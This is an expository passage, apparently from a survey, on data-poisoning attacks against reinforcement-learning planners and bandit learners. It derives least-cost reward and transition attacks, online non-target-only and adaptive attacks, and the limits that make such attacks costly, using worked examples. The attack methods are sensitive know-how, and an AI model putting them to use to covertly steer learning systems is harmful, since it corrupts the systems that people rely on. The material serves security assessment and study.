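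Under $\ell_\infty$, the upper bound is $2/\alpha$ times the lower one. This ratio is 2 when actions have no effect on transitions, but if $\alpha$ is 0, the lower bound is zero and therefore uninformative. Discounting helps because later rewards count for less. For an attack on rewards alone, the argument in the extended version by Rakhsha and colleagues replaces $\alpha$ with $1 - \gamma + \gamma\alpha$, which is always positive. Since the exact minimum is quick to compute, the bounds are mostly useful to an assessor for understanding what drives the cost.

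### Why rarely visited states are expensive

A two-state environment in which actions do not affect transitions shows how much the division by visit share matters. The learner spends a tenth of its time in state 1, where the target action earns 0.5 and the alternative 0.8. It spends the rest in state 2, where the two rewards are swapped. The attacker wants a margin of 0.1.

The target policy scores $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.77$, and the neighbour that deviates in state 1 scores 0.80. The neighbour's score has to fall by 0.13, which is its lead of 0.03 plus the margin of 0.1. The neighbour spends a tenth of its time in state 1, so $\chi = 0.13/0.1 = 1.3$ there. In state 2 the target action is already far enough ahead, so $\chi = 0$.

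If the attacker changes only the alternative action's reward in state 1, it has to lower it from 0.8 to −0.5. To keep the largest change as small as possible, it would instead raise the target action's reward by 0.65, to 1.15, and lower the alternative's by the same amount, to 0.15. The gap is then 1, which averages to 0.1 because the learner is in state 1 only a tenth of the time. Since $\alpha$ is 1 here, the lower bound is also 0.65, so no attack has a lower $\ell_\infty$ cost.

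The required change in state 1 is $0.3 + 0.1/\mu(1)$, the original gap plus the margin divided by the visit share. Changing only the visit shares gives these costs:

| Share of time in state 1 | $\chi$ in state 1 | $\chi$ in state 2 | Least $\ell_\infty$ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

With equal visits, the least cost is well under half its previous value, although the rewards are the same. In the last row, the attacker makes the largest changes in state 2, where the planner would have chosen the target action even without the attack. The learner visits state 2 so rarely that a lead of 0.3 there amounts to only 0.03 on average, so the attacker has to increase the lead to reach the margin.

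Most of this cost therefore comes from the margin the attacker requires. When the learner spends a tenth of its time in state 1, the margin of 0.1 accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3. With a margin close to zero, the attacker only has to close the gap of 0.3 in that state, at an $\ell_\infty$ cost of about 0.15 however often the learner visits it. An assessor who reports a high cost for installing a behaviour in a rare state should check how much of it remains when the margin shrinks, because a planner that computes the best policy exactly would follow the target policy at almost any positive margin.

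The claim that an attack on rewards is always possible assumes that a reward can take any value. If rewards in the example have to stay between 0 and 1, the gap in state 1 can be at most 1. The attacker can then only just reach a margin of 0.1, by setting the target action's reward to 1 and the alternative's to 0, and the largest change rises from 0.65 to 0.8. If the learner spent any less time in state 1, no attack on rewards could reach that margin.

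### The same calculation on recorded data

Ma and colleagues had solved a version of the problem a year earlier for a learner that estimates its model from a batch of records and uses discounted rewards. Their attacker chooses the recorded rewards $r$, and the learner then averages them and looks for the best policy, so the learner's optimisation problem sits inside the attacker's. They turn the two problems into one:

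$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\,\widehat{R},\,Q} \;\; & \|r - r^0\|_p \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & \widehat{R}(s,a) = \text{average of } r \text{ over the records of } (s,a), \\
& Q(s,a) = \widehat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \widehat{P}(s,a,s') \, Q(s', \pi_\dagger(s')), \\
& Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi_\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r^0$ holds the original rewards, and $\widehat{P}$ holds the transition probabilities that the learner estimates from the records. The problem is convex because of how the third line is written. The usual equation for the best policy includes the maximum value over actions in the next state, which is not linear. The last line already forces the target action to have the highest value, so Ma and colleagues can replace the maximum with that action's value.

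Requiring a fixed margin also ensures that a least-cost attack exists. If the target action only had to be strictly better than the others, the attacker could always make the changes slightly smaller and still succeed, so no attack would have the lowest cost. The margin raises the attack cost slightly.

Ma and colleagues prove that an attack always exists by using the fact that every table of action values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. They give every target action the value $\epsilon$ and every other action the value 0, then calculate the rewards that produce these values, which are $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\epsilon$ for the rest. Their example has two states, and the learner can stay or move. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin $\epsilon$ of 1, moving would earn 0.1 and staying −0.9. This method doesn't take the original rewards into account,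 and its cost is usually higher than necessary. In the example, its $\ell_2$ cost is 2.69, compared with a minimum of 2.

Ma and colleagues define the margin on action values rather than on the policy's overall score, which changes the attack cost for rarely visited states. By the identity above, a lead of $\epsilon$ in average reward over a neighbour is the same as a lead of $\epsilon/\mu$ in action value, where $\mu$ is the neighbour's visit share. In the example with visit shares, a margin of 0.1 on action values would require the gap in state 1 to move by 0.4, however often the learner went there. The $\ell_\infty$ cost would be 0.2, the same as for a bandit with those two arms. A reported margin of 0.1 can therefore require quite different reward changes in two papers, depending on how each defines the margin.

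The number of records can reverse the comparison again. Suppose the planner in that example estimates its model from 1,000 records, split between the states by visit share and equally between the two actions within each state. If state 1 receives a tenth of the visits, there are 50 records of each action there, and the least $\ell_1$ cost for the average-reward margin is $1.3 \times 50 = 65$. With equal visits, there are 250 records of each action, and the cost is $0.5 \times 250 = 125$. When state 1 is visited rarely, its rewards must change more, but it has so few records that the total cost is lower.

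Ma and colleagues also bound the cost in advance. Let $\Delta(\epsilon)$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best alternative to the target action leads it on the clean data, plus the margin (or zero if that is negative). With $n$ records in total and at least $n_{\min}$ for each pair of state and action, the least cost lies between

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\epsilon)\, n_{\min}^{1/p} \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\epsilon)\, n^{1/p} .$$

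In the stay-or-move example, staying is worth 10 and moving 9, so $\Delta$ is 2. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true minimum is 2. The range is wide and widens as the discount factor approaches 1, but the attacker can compute the bounds from the clean data without solving the optimisation problem.

Their grid-world experiments show the least-cost attack when actions lead to different states. One grid has two exits, a nearer one with a reward of 1 and a farther one with a reward of 2. Each step subtracts 1, so the learner's best plan is to take the nearer exit. The attacker redirected it to the farther exit at an $\ell_2$ cost of about 0.38, compared with a norm of 11.09 for the original rewards. The attack raised rewards along the route to the farther exit and lowered them along the other. Spreading changes along the routes can cost less than changing two rewards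 in a single state, so the lower bound has to allow for differences in where actions lead.

The result that any target policy is possible does not hold for every learner. The simulated vehicle in the same paper uses a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control method that fits a quadratic cost function to the data and derives a linear steering rule from it. An attacker can only install a rule that some quadratic cost function would produce, so Ma and colleagues choose the target by solving the control problem with a cost function the attacker chooses. The learner's fitting step also makes the attack problem hard to solve exactly, so they solve a stricter convex version instead. Their attack cost of 0.73 for the vehicle is therefore an upper limit on the least cost.

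### Changing transitions as well as rewards

An attacker who can alter the environment can also make an action unattractive by changing where it leads. Unlike reward changes, this can lower the action's value only by a limited amount, because the action cannot lead anywhere worse than the worst state. Rakhsha and colleagues also require each transition probability to keep at least a small fraction of its original size, so that the learner can still reach every state.

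Sometimes an attacker cannot succeed by changing transitions alone. If all the rewards in an environment differ by less than $\epsilon$, then so do the scores of any two policies, whatever the transitions. The attack also fails in the example with a rare state. A policy that takes the action worth 0.8 in both states earns 0.8 at every step, whatever the transitions, and no policy can earn more unless the rewards change.

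However, altering the transitions as well as the rewards can greatly reduce the reward change needed. An attacker who leaves the target policy's actions alone has to lower the other reward in state 1 by 1.3, because the penalty applies to only a tenth of the learner's steps. Suppose the attacker also makes the penalised action lead back to state 1 almost every time, instead of to state 2 nine times in ten. A policy that takes this action would then spend nearly all its time in state 1, and a penalty of about 0.13 would be enough.

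Whether the joint attack has a lower cost than the attack on rewards alone depends on the weights, $C_r$ for rewards and $C_p$ for transitions. The joint attack moves 0.9 from one transition probability to another, a total change of 1.8. With the weights that Rakhsha and colleagues use, $C_r = 3$ and $C_p = 1$, the attack on rewards alone costs 3.9 and the joint attack about 2.19. With equal weights the costs are 1.3 and about 1.93, so the attacker does better to change only the rewards.

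The threshold of $2C_p/(\gamma C_r)$ for the difference in value between two next states can miss savings from changing transitions. It compares only the cost of each change with how much the change lowers the action's value. Lowering a reward by one unit costs $C_r$, while moving a probability $q$ costs $2C_p q$ and lowers the value by $\gamma q$ times the difference. In the example, the two states differ in value by only 0.3 and the threshold is 0.67 (with $C_r = 3$ and $C_p = 1$), so by this rule the attacker should change only the reward. But the rule ignores that moving probability also changes how often the deviating policy returns to the state. The exact program for attacks that spare the target policy's actions includes this effect. For average reward, it increases the value of each next state by the margin times the expected number of steps the target policy takes to return to the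 state where the learner deviated. From state 2 the learner needs ten steps on average to return to state 1, so the difference is $0.3 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.3$, well above the threshold. Changing transitions is therefore most useful to an attacker who has to secure a margin in a state the learner seldom visits.

The unrestricted joint problem is much harder than the one for rewards alone because it is not convex. Visit shares depend on the transitions, so they become unknowns too once transitions can change. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, such as a visit share times a transition probability or a visit share times a reward. An attack halfway between two successful attacks may fail, and a solver may return an attack that has a lower cost than any successful attack close to it but not the lowest cost overall.

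The difficulty disappears if the attacker leaves both the rewards and the transitions of the target policy's actions as they were. The target policy's visit shares then stay fixed. A neighbour's visit share does change, but one divided by it is the expected number of steps between visits, and for average reward this is linear in the transition probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)} = 1 + \sum_{s' \ne s} \widehat{P}(s,a,s') \, T(s',s),$$

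where $T(s',s)$ is the expected time the target policy takes to get from $s'$ to $s$. The problem becomes convex again and splits into $|S|(|A|-1)$ separate small problems, one for each unwanted action in each state.

Rakhsha and colleagues use this restricted problem to search for solutions to the full one. They generate many altered versions of the environment using partial reward and transition attacks, solve the restricted problem from each, and keep the lowest-cost result. A longer search may find a lower-cost attack, so their costs for attacks on both rewards and transitions are upper limits, whereas their costs for attacks on rewards alone are true minimums.

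### The four-state simulation

Rakhsha and colleagues compare these attacks in a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. An action moves the learner in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the fourth gives a reward that varies between −5 and 5 across experiments. The attacker wants the learner to go right in every state, with a margin between 0 and 1, and the cost is the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

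The original rewards in this chain depend on the state but not the action, so any disadvantage of going right comes from where it leads. An attack that leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged has to make the rewards for going left and right differ in every state it changes. An observer who knew that the two should be equal would notice even a small difference at once.

As the margin grew, the cost of attacking rewards rose, but these attacks always succeeded. Attacks on transitions alone failed above a margin of about 0.85. In the extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues report a limit of about 0.75 for discounted rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. Because they searched for transition attacks with a heuristic, the true limits could be somewhat higher.

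Leaving the target policy's actions unaltered raised the cost, and the bounds limit how large the increase could be for an attack on rewards. If the random next state is equally likely to be any of the four, two actions with different intended destinations overlap by 0.1, so $\alpha$ is 0.1. The restricted attack could therefore cost up to 20 times as much as the unrestricted one. In the example with a rare state, it cost exactly twice as much.

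In the extended version, the joint attack could cost much less than an attack on rewards or transitions alone, and much less than a joint attack that did not alter the rewards or transitions for the target policy's actions. The same was true in the nine-state navigation task. Rakhsha and colleagues do not report how this difference in cost varies with the weights.

They also measured how long each calculation took as the chain grew:

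| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 14.98 s | 126.97 s |
| Both, sparing the target policy's actions | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 1.27 s |
| Both, unrestricted | 8.35 s | 42.45 s | 273.20 s |

An assessor can therefore compute the least cost of a reward attack for hundreds of margins and target policies in a few minutes, at least in an environment of this size. The joint attack takes several minutes for a single setting with 100 states and gives only an upper limit on the least cost. These timings apply to environments small enough to describe in a table of states and actions, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments to future work.

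## Keeping the total cost low while the agent learns

An attacker who poisons a planner's reward table incurs the cost of the change once. An online learner collects a new reward at every step, and the attacker incurs a cost each time the learner takes an action whose reward the attack alters. As the two-arm example showed, the change with the lowest one-off cost can therefore have the highest total cost over time. To keep the total low, the attacker has to stop incurring costs once the learner follows the target policy.

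### Average mismatch and average cost

Rakhsha and colleagues judge an online attack by two averages. The average mismatch is the share of steps at which the learner's action departs from the target policy:

$$\text{AvgMiss}(T) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\big[a_t \ne \pi_\dagger(s_t)\big] .$$

The average cost, in the $\ell_1$ version that suits online attacks, is the mean size of the change per step. The attacker wants both averages to tend to zero as training goes on, so the number of departures and the total cost must both grow sublinearly. Attacks with the same average mismatch can have different average costs. In the earlier example over 10,000 rounds, both attacks have an average mismatch of 0.01, but the average cost is 0.004 for lowering the better arm's reward and 0.2 for changing both arms' rewards.

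### Why a no-regret learner rarely departs from the target policy

The attacker in this framework computes a poisoned MDP in which the target policy is best by the margin $\epsilon$, then gives the learner rewards from that MDP instead of the real one. The attacker does not need to follow what the learner is doing, because a no-regret learner will find the best policy in whatever environment it experiences, and here that is the target policy.

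In a bandit, every pull of a non-target arm loses at least $\epsilon$ in poisoned reward, so a learner with a regret of $G$ can make at most $G/\epsilon$ such pulls. If the margin $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the regret is 12, it makes at most 120.

With several states, a departure might earn a good reward now and lead somewhere bad, so the loss need not show up at once. Rakhsha and colleagues deal with this by using action values, which include later rewards. The identity that links action values to policy scores implies that a departure in state $s$ lowers the action value by the neighbour's shortfall divided by its visit share. Each departure therefore loses at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it deviates. Writing $V(s)$ for the value of state $s$ under the target policy and $\rho^*$ for that policy's average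 reward, both in the poisoned MDP, they obtain for each step

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\max}} \, \Pr\big[a_t \ne \pi_\dagger(s_t)\big] \;\le\; \rho^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t] + \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] .$$

The next step is to add these inequalities up over all $T$ steps. The terms $\rho^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t]$ add up to the expected regret. The state values cancel in pairs, since each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last remain. The result is

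$$\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}] \;\le\; \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2 \max_s |V(s)| \Big) .$$

The last term does not grow with time, so the number of departures grows no faster than the regret. Because the regret is measured on the poisoned rewards, a better learner does what the attacker intends more often.

The bound can be loose. In the earlier example with a rarely visited state, the learner spends a tenth of its time in state 1 and the rest in state 2, so $\mu_{\max}$ is 0.9. With a margin of 0.1, the formula uses a loss of only about 0.11 for each departure, although a departure in state 1 loses at least 1. The formula also doesn't show the margin's full effect, because regret depends on the margin too. A learner needs more trials to tell similar options apart, so a small margin means both a smaller loss per departure and, for many algorithms, a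 larger total regret.

### Leaving the target policy's rewards alone

Few departures are not enough to keep the total cost down if the attacker also pays when the learner follows the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore add a constraint to the planner's problem:

$$\widehat{R}(s, \pi_\dagger(s)) = R(s, \pi_\dagger(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s .$$

They call an attack that meets it non-target-only. Only the reward for a neighbour's deviating action can now close the gap between that neighbour and the target policy, so the solution is the original reward minus the shortfall $\chi$ from the planning problem:

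$$\widehat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \chi_\epsilon(s,a) .$$

Under this attack the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows the target policy and at most the largest $\chi$ when it departs. The expected total cost is then at most

$$\max_{s,a} \chi_\epsilon(s,a) \times \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2 \max_s |V(s)| \Big) ,$$

which is sublinear whenever the regret is. If the regret grows with the logarithm of $T$, so does this limit on the cost.

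The opposite approach is to leave the other actions alone and make the target action more attractive. Jun and colleagues point out that this is bound to be inefficient in a bandit, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target arm in nearly every round, and each pull adds to the attack cost. Changing the rewards of both arms has the same flaw to a lesser degree. In the two-arm example, the even split and the attack on the better arm both cost 0.2 per round on average while the learner pulls both arms equally often. Once the learner starts to prefer the target arm, the even split costs more.

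The regret bound applies to average reward. For discounted rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues instead count suboptimal steps, where the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If the target policy beats every other policy by at least $\epsilon$, and "near-optimal" means within less than $\epsilon$ of the best, then only the target policy is near-optimal. The suboptimal steps are then exactly those where the learner departs from the target policy. The same kind of limit applies to attacks that also alter transitions, with the largest combined change for any state and action replacing the largest $\chi$.

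### The two-arm example over a million rounds

The bounds leave open how large a margin the attacker should choose. To see what is at stake, suppose the learner in the two-arm example uses UCB, short for upper confidence bound. UCB is one of the most common bandit algorithms, and Jun and colleagues attack a version of it that picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + 3\sigma \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}} ,$$

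where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average reward the learner has seen from arm $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times it has pulled that arm, $t$ is the round and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for an arm the learner has seldom tried and creeps up as time passes, so the learner goes back to a neglected arm every so often.

The attacker lowers the better arm until its average is $m$ below the target arm's. The learner pulls the target arm in almost every round, so that arm's bonus soon becomes negligible. It returns to the better arm only while the better arm's bonus exceeds $m$, which gives

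$$n \approx \frac{9\sigma^2 \log T}{m^2}, \qquad \text{total cost} \approx (0.3 + m) \, \frac{9\sigma^2 \log T}{m^2} .$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a million rounds, $9\sigma^2 \log T$ is about 1.24.

| Attack | Margin | Rounds changed | Change each time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the better arm | 0.05 | 497 | 0.35 | 174 |
| Lower the better arm | 0.1 | 124 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Lower the better arm | 0.3 | 14 | 0.6 | 8 |
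| Move both arms | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 200,000 |

These figures are rough illustrations that leave out the noise in the averages, the target arm's remaining bonus and the rounds in which the learner first tries each arm. They also assume that the attacker knows both means. The theorem by Jun and colleagues covers an attacker without this knowledge. For a margin of 0.1, it guarantees with 95% probability that the total stays below about 75, compared with the 50 in the table.

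Smaller changes lead to a larger total cost. Lowering the margin from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces each change from 0.6 to 0.35 but makes the total more than twenty times as large. The reduction is small because each change has to cover the original gap of 0.3 whatever the margin. The only attack in the table with changes below 0.3 alters both arms, and its total cost is 4,000 times that of the attack on the better arm with the same margin.

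The attack in the third row is the stealthiest judged by total cost, but the most conspicuous judged by single rewards, because it lowers each reward it changes by six standard deviations. The attack on both arms changes a million rewards, but it shifts each by two standard deviations, which is well within what chance can produce.

The length of the run matters much less for the attack on the better arm than for the attack that moves both arms. For a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 83 changed rewards at 10,000 rounds and about 41 more at a million rounds, while the cost of moving both arms rises from 2,000 to 200,000.

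### The four-state chain with an online learner

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the theory in the four-state chain from the planning experiments. They fixed the reward of the variable state at −2.5 and the margin at 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The learner used UCRL, an algorithm that extends the idea behind UCB to environments with several states and has a sublinear regret guarantee.

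The experiments compared no attack with three attacks on rewards: the unrestricted solutions to the planning problem under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and the non-target-only attack. The non-target-only attack forced the learner onto the target policy, and its average cost fell towards zero. The total cost of the unrestricted attacks grew in proportion to time.

In the extended version, the attacker changes rewards and transitions together, and the contrast between the two kinds of attack persists. Rakhsha and colleagues also added a second learner, which maximises discounted reward with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated action values and updates one entry after each step. Its average mismatch and average cost fell at first and then levelled off, whereas for UCRL they kept falling. The Q-learner explored at a constant rate of 0.001, so it kept departing from the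 target policy and the attacker kept incurring costs.

How much this matters in practice depends on the exploration rate. In the two-arm example, a learner that picks an arm at random in one round out of a thousand would pull the better arm about 500 times in a million rounds while exploring. At 0.4 per pull, the attack would cost 200. That total grows linearly with the number of rounds, so it is not sublinear, but it is a thousandth of the cost of moving both arms. Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments cover a single chain and a single navigation task, which is little evidence about which algorithms are most exposed, and they acknowledge that the question remains unsettled.

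### How low the total can go in a bandit

Bandits are simple enough for researchers to prove how the least total cost grows. Jun and colleagues use as a baseline the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows the mean of every arm. The attacker lowers the rewards of each non-target arm by the amount its mean exceeds the target arm's, plus a small $\epsilon$. Against any learner whose regret grows with $\log T$, the total cost of this attack also grows with $\log T$.

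An attacker without that knowledge could subtract the same constant from every non-target arm's rewards. This works only if the constant exceeds the largest lead over the target, which the attacker does not know, and it lowers the rewards of arms with smaller leads more than necessary. If one arm leads the target by 0.3 and another by 0.05, a constant just above 0.3 lowers the second arm's rewards by about six times as much as necessary.

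Alice, the attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper, estimates the leads as she goes. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, she subtracts just enough to bring that arm's average below the target arm's by a safety allowance, which shrinks as the target arm accumulates data. They analyse this attack against UCB and against $\epsilon$-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average so far but sometimes picks one at random. (This $\epsilon$ is a probability and has nothing to do with the margin.) If the probability of a random choice falls in proportion to $1/t$, Alice's total cost against $\epsilon$-greedy is of order

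$$\Big( \sum_i \Delta_i \Big) \log T + \sigma K \sqrt{\log T} ,$$

up to $\log\log T$ factors, where $K$ is the number of arms and $\Delta_i$ is arm $i$'s lead over the target arm, or zero if it has none. The first term matches the oracle attack. The second is the price of not knowing the means, and over a long run it becomes small by comparison.

The trade-off between the size of a change and the total does not apply to $\epsilon$-greedy. This learner's random choices do not depend on the rewards, so a larger margin doesn't make it explore less. If it explores with probability $2/t$ in the two-arm example, it pulls the better arm about 14 times in a million rounds, whatever the margin. The total is then about $14 \times (0.3 + m)$, so using the smallest margin that noise allows minimises both the total and the size of each change.

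The attack in Liu and Shroff (2019), *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, works without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward by an estimate of that arm's lead over the target arm. The estimate is the difference between the two observed averages plus an error allowance for each. With high probability it is at least the true lead, so the target arm appears best, and it exceeds the true lead by at most twice the sum of the allowances, which shrink as data come in. Any learner whose regret grows with $\log T$ will then pull the other arms only rarely, so the total attack cost is again of order $\log T$.

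If Alice knows that the learner uses UCB and also knows the number of rounds in advance, she can attack with a margin proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which lowers the total cost to order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. In the two-arm example, a single change that pushes the better arm's average 1.12 below the target arm's outweighs the largest bonus it will receive in a million rounds, so the learner never chooses the better arm again. The change costs about 1.4, less than a fifth of the lowest total in the table. But it gives the learner a reward of about −0.6, which is fourteen standard deviations below the better arm's true mean of 0.8.

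Jun and colleagues did not settle whether an attacker could match this growth rate without knowing the number of rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that an attacker can, by lowering an arm's average reward further each time the learner pulls it. After $n$ pulls, the attack keeps that average at least $3\sigma \times 1.1^n$ below the target arm's. This margin grows exponentially with $n$, while the exploration bonus grows only with $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the learner pulls the arm only on the order of $\log\log T$ times. Ignoring the allowance for noise, the two-arm example would need about 6 pulls in a million rounds, at a total cost of about 5.

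Zuo also proved a lower bound on the total cost, which the paper describes as the first. Suppose an attack makes UCB pull the target arm in all but a small fraction of rounds. The last time the learner pulls the target arm, that arm must have the higher index, even though the better arm has a higher true mean and a larger bonus because the learner has pulled it less often. The attacker must have offset both advantages. The cost is lowest if the learner has pulled the better arm only once, and even then it is at least of order $\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, where $\Delta$ is the better arm's lead. In the two-arm example, Zuo's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.5, roughly a third of the cost of the single large change.

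For $\epsilon$-greedy, Zuo's lower bound is of order $\Delta \log T$, because the attacker has to offset rewards from every random pull. Zuo concludes that UCB may be easier to exploit. UCB explores only when its estimates favour exploring, so an attacker who controls those estimates can prevent it.

That conclusion relies on changes of unlimited size. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) reaches a less alarming conclusion for rewards that stay between 0 and 1. It proves that UCB keeps its regret sublinear against any attack whose expected total cost grows more slowly than $\log T$. Forcing a learner onto a worse arm for most of the run makes its regret linear, so such an attack needs a total cost of at least order $\log T$. The paper also constructs an attack that achieves this rate against any learner with regret of order $\log T$. In the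 two-arm example, the floor at 0 lets the attacker lower the better arm's average by at most 0.8, for a margin of 0.5. The learner would return to that arm about 5 times, at a total cost of about 4 instead of 1.4.

A floor limits the attacker more when the target arm is already close to it. With a floor of 0 and a target mean of 0.05, lowering the other arms can produce a margin of at most 0.05, and with a target mean of 0 it produces none. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies this case for a UCB learner that starts with recorded data, which the attacker poisons before the learner begins to act. Let $e$ be the height of the target arm's average above the floor. Raising it costs an amount proportional to $e$. Suppressing the other arms costs an amount proportional to $1/e^2$, because the number of poisoned records needed to overcome their bonuses falls with the square of the margin.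 The total, $ae + b/e^2$ with $a$ and $b$ constant, is lowest when $ae$ is twice $b/e^2$. Near the floor, the lowest-cost attack therefore spends about two thirds of its cost on the target arm, which a non-target-only attack would leave unchanged. This is consistent with the earlier argument against raising the target arm's reward, because the cost of changing recorded data is incurred once and not in every round.

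### Attacks that respond to the learner's progress

A non-target-only attack on an MDP can keep the total cost low and still take a very long time to work. Zhang and colleagues study this delay by comparing fixed and adaptive attacks. In a fixed attack, the change to a reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, it also depends on what the learner has learned so far, which for Q-learning is its whole table of action values. Their attacker can read this table at every step, so it has far more information than the attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' framework. They measure cost as a waiting time in rounds and cap the size of each change.

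Zhang and colleagues' learner takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Under a fixed attack, it learns the target action in a remote state only if it reaches that state often enough, and the attacker cannot speed this up. With two actions available, the learner takes the one it currently rates lower only 5% of the time. Reaching a state that requires five such steps in a row has a probability of about one in three million per attempt, and each extra step makes this twenty times smaller. Their upper bound on the time the fixed attack needs can grow exponentially with the number of states.

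The adaptive attack handles one state at a time, starting with the one farthest from where the learner begins. It first poisons rewards so that the learner's policy temporarily leads to that state, then installs the target action once the learner arrives. It then moves on to the next state without disturbing the earlier ones. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of states if the attacker wants to control the learner's behaviour in only a few of them. For a learner with two actions and 10% exploration, part of the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of 20 with each additional state the attacker wants to control. The attack also needs a cap high enough that it never restricts the attack.

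On a chain of five states, the fixed attack with a cap of 0.2 took an average of 9,430 rounds out of 100,000 to impose the target policy. The adaptive attack with a cap of 1 took 30.4 rounds, and a version that Zhang and colleagues improved with a learning algorithm took 13. Some of this difference comes from the higher cap, although raising the cap improved fixed attacks only slightly. At a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

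Another experiment gave every attack a generous cap of 2 and varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states. The time for the best fixed attack found grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length, while the time for the adaptive attacks grew linearly. Much of the evidence that fixed attacks are slow comes from this experiment, because the theorem about them only gives an upper limit for one particular attack and does not prove that every fixed attack must be slow.

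An attack that is fast by this measure may not have a low total cost. Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack also raises the reward for target actions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cap of 0.2, it adds at least 0.01 whenever the learner takes a target action in a state the attacker cares about, so its total grows as long as the learner keeps visiting such states. The adaptive attack changes a reward only when the learner's next update would otherwise leave another action ranked above the target action. Zhang and colleagues do not add up the changes for either attack, so their results don't show which has the lower total.

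Adaptation also makes the rewards less consistent. A fixed attack shifts the reward for a given step by the same amount every time, so to the learner it looks like an ordinary environment with different rewards. The adaptive attack computes each change from the current gap between two estimates, divided by the learning rate. Suppose the target action's estimate is 0.2 and an unaltered reward would bring the other action's estimate to 0.65. With a learning rate of 0.9, the attacker has to lower the reward by a little over 0.5 to keep the other action's estimate below the target's. If the target action's estimate is 0.7 the next time an unaltered reward would bring the other's to 0.65, no change is needed. The learner can therefore receive different rewards for the same action in the same state, even when the environment produces the same reward both times.

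Alice's attack on UCB is also adaptive, and it distorts the rewards in two ways. She leaves the first reward from each arm unchanged and has to compensate at the second pull. In the two-arm example with a margin of 0.1, this lowers the second reward from the better arm by at least 0.8, about twice the typical later change. After that, she sets each change so that the arm's average equals the ceiling she has chosen, which cancels the arm's own noise. The rewards the learner receives then follow the ceiling's movements instead of scattering around a fixed mean, so they can reveal an attack even when the total cost is low.

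## What makes a cheap attack impossible or more expensive

The online attacks in the previous section keep their total cost low because the attacker can usually change a reward by any amount, change one action's reward without affecting the others, and learn what it needs to know about the environment at little extra cost. A real system may restrict any of these abilities, which raises the minimum cost of an attack. Under such restrictions, no successful attack has a sublinear cost for some target policies.

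### The smallest change that can work

Zhang and colleagues cap each change to a reward at $\Delta$ and calculate how high the cap must be for an attack on Q-learning to succeed. Adding $\Delta$ to every reward raises a discounted total by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. They prove that no attack within the cap can raise or lower the total by more than this, so after enough training, every action value that the learner estimates lies within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value. One estimate can be too high and another too low, so an attack can close a gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ between the values of two actions.

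Let $g$ be the smallest lead, over all states, that the best action has over the runner-up, and let $G$ be the largest lead that it has over the target action. If the attacker wants one particular action in each state, the thresholds are

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, g, \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, G, \qquad \Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\, G .$$

If the cap is below $\Delta_1$, the learner eventually settles on the best policy, whatever the attacker's target. If the cap is below $\Delta_2$, the learner may not settle on the best policy, but it eventually departs from the target policy in at least one state. If the cap is above $\Delta_3$, a fixed attack can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a finite number of rounds.

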